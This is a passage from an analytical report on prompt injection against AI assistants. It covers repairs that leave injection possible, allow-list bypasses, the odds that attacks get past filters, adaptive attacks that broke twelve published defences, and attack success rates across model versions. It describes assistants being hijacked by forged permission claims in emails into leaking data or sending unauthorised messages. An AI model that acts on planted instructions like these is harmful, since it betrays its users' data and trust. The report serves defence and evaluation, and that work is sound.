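To show that an old attack works again, a researcher has to see it succeed, see it fail after the fix, and then see it succeed unchanged on the same product. None of the accounts of these attacks includes all three. The account of the Comet attack comes closest, but Brave did not say in its later note whether the original comment had started working again. The lack of such reports is weak evidence that old attacks stay fixed, because few people rerun them and a security company gets more attention for a new attack than for repeating an old one.

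The four events also reflect differently on the vendor. A variant like ZombieAgent can succeed even when the earlier fix works as intended, whereas Perplexity's first fix for Comet did not.

### Repairs that leave the injection possible

Most of the fixes whose details are known blocked one route for sending data out but left the assistant able to follow a stranger's instructions, so the next researcher only had to find another route. Even an old route may still work. In its ZombieAgent research, Radware also made ChatGPT leak data through images in the user's browser, a route OpenAI had first restricted in December 2023. Radware calls this version less reliable and easier to block, and doesn't explain how its images passed OpenAI's check.

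Allow lists fail when a trusted domain passes requests on to other sites. According to IT-Administrator's *Copilot verriet alles per Linkklick*, the list that SearchLeak bypassed approved every address ending in bing.com. Such an entry covers future Microsoft services and old ones that nobody has checked for forwarding. The article repeats Varonis' advice to check these lists for domains that will fetch an outside address on request. A company would have to repeat that check whenever an approved domain gained a service.

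Adding one connector can create many new combinations of entry and exit. Suppose an assistant has four places where a stranger can put text and five ways to send data out, which makes 20 pairs. A new connector that does both raises the total to 5 × 6 = 30. A vendor that tests only the new connector on its own would miss nine of the ten new pairs.

Persistent memory creates a different problem, because a fix that stops attackers from planting new false entries doesn't necessarily delete the old ones. Microsoft's advisory doesn't tell users to check their saved memories.

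Outsiders also have trouble seeing when a hosted assistant changes. Manifold could compare two numbered versions of Claude's browser extension, but Copilot and ChatGPT run on their makers' servers. A researcher who gets different results from them in March and June can't tell whether the vendor changed the model, a filter or a tool, or whether the difference is due to chance. A build number shown with each answer would help, even if the vendor kept the code private.

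### What a 99 per cent filter is worth

An injection classifier lowers the odds of an attack and rarely rules it out. Suppose a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. By the same formula as for reproducing a reported attack, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.366 = 0.634, or about 63 per cent.

| Independent attempts | Filter stops 99% | Filter stops 99.9% | Filter stops 99.99% |
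|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63.2% | 9.5% |

If a filter misses a tenth as many attack emails as before, the attacker must send about ten times as many for the same chance of success. This helps a lot against someone typing each email by hand, but less against someone using a mailing program.

Real attempts are not independent. A filter may return the same result each time for the same email, in which case 100 copies all pass or all fail. The attacker then needs 100 different emails to get 100 separate chances, but one that passes may work on thousands of people.

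Targets also differ in how well they resist an attack. If half of all assistants resist it completely and the other half fall for 2 per cent of attempts, the average success rate is 1 per cent, as before. But after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded against only 43 per cent of the assistants, because repeated attempts don't work on the resistant half. Published results show this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which one attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6 and 63 per cent.

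Attackers who learn from their failures have the opposite effect. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks an assistant, reads the reply and changes its approach. When they scored only the attacker's first message, the success rate was between 0 and 1 per cent, so a test that stopped there would have made the assistants look almost perfectly safe. Vendors can learn too, for example by blocking a sender after several suspicious emails. The formula therefore shows why a small failure rate matters, but it is a poor forecast for any particular mailbox.

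### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all sell assistants that need such defences. Most of the defences were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero, but those tests had usually used a fixed set of old attacks or a weak automated search.

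The researchers used four methods. One calculated which changes to the words would most affect the model. Another trained a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for success. In the third, a program repeatedly varied the most successful texts and tested the results. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 participants. In all four, the attacker sees how well each attempt worked and uses the result to choose the next one.

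Two of the 12 defences mainly address jailbreaking. The table shows how most of the others did against the automated attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
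| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate models that try to detect injections | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model that tries to detect injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

Static attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against the first two defences and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. On a selection of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, and at least one human participant succeeded in every case.

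These figures show that a determined attacker could break each defence, but not how much effort a criminal would need. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. When they attacked the detectors, their program could also see each detector's confidence score, which an outsider attacking Copilot wouldn't see. They mostly attacked assistants in standard research tests, so the rates don't carry over to Copilot or ChatGPT. In an earlier, smaller study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues also got past all eight defences they tested, with success rates consistently above 50 per cent.

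A vendor that tests a fix only by rerunning the reported email doesn't learn whether the fix stops adapted versions of the attack. Google said it had also tried many variations of the Gemini invitation attacks, which is a better test, but Or Yair still found a way past Google's confirmation check within two months of that statement.

### Must agents always fall for prompt injection?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that some attacks will remain possible however well vendors train their models. They reject the common view that prompt injection means instructions hidden in data. For example, an email asking for a travel refund may say that the head of department has approved it. That claim is not an instruction and may be true, so the assistant has to decide whether to believe it.

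Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their argument on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that sharing information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and on what terms it is shared. They apply the same five questions to an assistant's actions. An attacker can lie about any of the answers, for example by inventing the user's permission. Even if the assistant gets all five right, an attacker can offer false reasons why acting would serve the user, such as a claim that an important client is about to leave.

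The proof compares an honest request, which the assistant should act on, with one made up by an attacker, which it should refuse. The two situations look identical to the assistant, so it acts with the same probability, *p*, in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *p*. These two error probabilities always add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other.

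The proof is correct, but as the paper points out, it doesn't establish that such pairs exist in every product. If the assistant can check the claim, the two situations no longer look the same. The most common successful trick in the paper's experiment was a forged message from the user, quoted inside a stranger's email. An assistant with access to the mailbox could search the user's sent mail for that message. The team that tested 63 email applications used this approach against false claims about the mailbox, and no attack succeeded in 480 trials. Other claims, such as that the user gave permission by phone, are harder to check.

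The two errors also aren't equally harmful. Suppose that, of 1,000 emails that look alike to the assistant, one is an attack. An assistant that always acts causes one loss, and one that always refuses turns down 999 honest requests. Refusing is the better policy if the loss is more than 999 times as bad as turning down an honest request. That could easily be true of sending out a password but is unlikely for confirming a meeting. The proof shows that an assistant can't be both completely safe and completely useful when attacks and honest requests look alike to it. Designers can still choose safety for the few actions that could do serious harm.

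The experiment is strong evidence that a defence can look much better than it is. A language model wrote emails to make an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a message that the user hadn't authorised. For each of 150 scenarios, it had three separate runs of up to 15 tries. Emails written without feedback from earlier tries had worked in 0.67 per cent of cases. At that rate, 45 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 26 per cent of the time. The adaptive attacker succeeded in 96.7 per cent of scenarios, and its first email worked in 61.4 per cent of cases.

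The setup made the attacker's job easier in some ways. The attacker could read the assistant's standing instructions, which told it to send emails when appropriate without asking the user first. Any unauthorised email also counted as a success, even if it contained nothing private. A product that asked for confirmation or limited who could receive its emails would have stopped some of these attacks.

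Replacing the model would have given only limited protection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took the best emails written against Claude and sent them unchanged to assistants running other models. The emails worked in 63.3 per cent of cases on GPT-5.4, 89.3 per cent on GPT-5.2 and 92.6 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro.

The paper also found that training against one kind of attack can make other behaviour worse. SecAlign is a version of Meta's LLaMA model trained to resist prompt injection. When the user asked only for a summary and an email falsely claimed permission for a reply, SecAlign sent the reply in 88.2 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent for ordinary LLaMA. On emails from *LLMail-Inject*, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign warned the user of only 54.6 per cent of the injections, compared with 89.8 per cent for LLaMA.

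The paper's test of injection classifiers is less persuasive. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier, had to distinguish emails that claimed permission from nearly identical ones that didn't. They scored between 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the researchers had matched the vocabulary of the two groups, and whether the permission was real depended on the user's request, which the classifiers never saw. The test shows that a classifier without access to the request won't catch this kind of email, but it leaves open whether one with access would also fail.

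### Scores for successive models

A system card is a company document describing a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards contain the longest series of prompt-injection results, but the tests changed from one card to the next.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser, adaptive attacker | 100 per environment | 8.0% of attacks, or 1.4% with improved safeguards |
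| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with extended thinking | 1 and 200 | 17.8% and 78.6%, or 57.1% after 200 with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, with extended thinking | — | 31.5% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, with extended thinking | — | 3.70% without safeguards |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, which also reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against the same model in a restricted coding environment. A single score for "Claude" would hide the difference between that environment and computer use, where the model operates programs through the screen as a person would. In computer use, the model sees more text from strangers and has more ways to act on it.

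In the table, the success rate of browser attacks on Claude rises from 8.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 31.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. This would show that Claude became much easier to attack only if Anthropic had used the same attacker, environments and way of counting for both models. The fall from 63 to 2.0 per cent on Gray Swan's tests also doesn't mean that Opus 5 is 30 times as safe as Opus 4.5, since the attacker had 100 attempts in one case and 15 in the other.

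Comparisons within one system card are safer. For the Opus 5 card of July 2026, Anthropic ran several models through the same browser test. Attacks succeeded at a rate of 31.5 per cent against Opus 4.8 and 3.70 per cent against Opus 5, but only 0.93 per cent against the smaller Sonnet 5. A developer who replaced Sonnet 5 with Opus 5, and had no other safeguards, would have made a browser assistant about four times as easy to hijack by this measure. Turning off extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering, lowered the rate for Opus 4.8 to 17.8 per cent but raised it for Opus 5 to 4.30 per cent.

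Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's card for other companies' models on Gray Swan's test. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.8 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For the three variants of its successor, GPT-5.6, the rates were 20.0 per cent for Sol, 30.4 for Terra and 43.9 for Luna. Moving from GPT-5.5 to the newer Luna would have more than doubled the attackers' success rate on this test. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and chose which results to publish, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

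These results show how a fix might weaken even if no one changes it. If the fix relies partly on the model refusing, a new model or a different setting can change the refusal rate. The results don't show that this has happened to any of the fixes in this report.

Outsiders have less information about other companies. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives one score for known attacks through connectors, and Google had published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed directly to GPT-5.6 rarely worked, while attacks through tools and outside content, the route used against connected assistants, succeeded more often.

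The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the best result so far, with no successful attacks against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The model alone failed in about 4 per cent of cases, so this result presumably includes the effect of Anthropic's safeguards. By the usual statistical standard, it is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent in similar scenarios, and a new kind of attack could succeed more often. On his blog, Bruce Schneier concludes that blocking all prompt injection is impossible but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases".

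### What several layers of defence achieve

Imperfect defences still make attacks harder. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives results for its Chrome extension against an adaptive attacker. With Opus 4.5 and no added safeguards, 8.0 per cent of attacks succeeded. The safeguards from the extension's first preview lowered this only to 7.6 per cent, but improved ones lowered it to 1.4 per cent. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 71 attempts for one success, up from about 13 without safeguards. Anthropic still writes that prompt injection is "far from a solved problem".

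The extra attempts take the attacker time and give the vendor failed emails to study, and a burst of them may reveal the attacker. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried but still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Most people who attack a mailbox won't have a research team's skill or computing power. In *LLMail-Inject*, a combination of defences also did better than any single defence.

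A second layer helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Two filters that each miss 10 per cent of malicious emails would together miss 1 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated, but still 10 per cent if they missed the same emails. Filters trained on similar examples probably share many mistakes, and an email worded as a polite request to a colleague may well pass them all. A filter and a limit on where data can go have less in common, so an attacker needs a separate trick for each, as Aim Labs needed for EchoLeak.

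### Limiting what a stranger's text can cause

Some developers assume that the model will sometimes follow a planted instruction, so they design the system to limit what can happen when it does. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions FIDES, a Microsoft design based on information-flow control, but gives no results for it.

Information-flow control uses the same idea as the origin labels that Wang and colleagues added to BrowserOS. Software outside the model checks the labels against a fixed rule before every action. In the earlier example of Maria and the email about garden furniture, the assistant could summarise the email. But the software would stop it from loading a picture from an outside address or deleting the dentist appointment, however the email was worded and whichever model the assistant used.

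Once Maria asks about all her mail, every answer depends partly on what strangers wrote, so the assistant can do very little afterwards without her approval. A designer can ease this restriction by giving the stranger's email to a second model that has no tools and can return only a simple answer, such as a date or a yes or no. A yes or no carries at most one bit, so it can't contain an instruction, but the stranger can still make the answer wrong.

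Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that this kind of isolation also blocks honest requests. If the head of department really has approved the refund, an assistant that may not act on outside text will ignore the approval. The objection is fair, but the user can prevent some of these failures by saying in advance what is allowed. In another of their tests, a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised with a request to write to someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user had said that external messages needed approval, neither model wrote to the outsider. GPT-5.2 still did in 12 per cent of cases, down from 65 per cent without that instruction, so it is safer to enforce a rule like this in ordinary software than to rely on the model's instructions.

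These designs should last longer than a filter, because rewording an email doesn't change where it came from. They can still fail if the software misses a route. For example, a rule covering only pictures in Copilot's answers would have missed ReLeak's saved files. The vendor has to extend the rules with every new feature, and customers can't see whether it has.

### What a dated retest should record

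A useful retest would let someone else repeat it and compare the results. It should record:

- the date, the product and its edition, and the version number if there is one;
- the model and its settings, including extended thinking;
- which connectors were on, what was in memory, and whether the account was new;
- the result for the original attack, unchanged, and separately for variants written to get past the repair;
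- the number of attempts, and how many times the assistant read the planted text, followed it and let data out;
- who ran the test and whether they sell a related product;
- what the vendor says it changed, and when.

An account's age matters because assistants use earlier exchanges to judge what the user wants. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a history of legitimate requests from a colleague, the share of that colleague's improper requests it carried out fell from 29.9 to 7.0 per cent. A test on an empty account could therefore overstate how vulnerable an assistant is for a long-standing user.

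Counting each stage separately also keeps testers from crediting the fix when an attack failed for another reason. If the assistant's search never retrieved the planted email, the attack never reached the fix, so the test doesn't show whether the fix works. A tester can check whether the search finds the email by asking the assistant a harmless question that only that email answers.

The more times a tester tries an attack, the stronger the claim they can make about it. If an attack fails *n* times in a row under the same conditions, its true success rate is probably below about 3/*n*. After ten failures, the rate could still plausibly be as high as about 26 per cent, according to the exact formula, which is more accurate than 3/*n* for so few attempts. These results apply only to the email tested, so attempts with a reworded email have to be counted separately.
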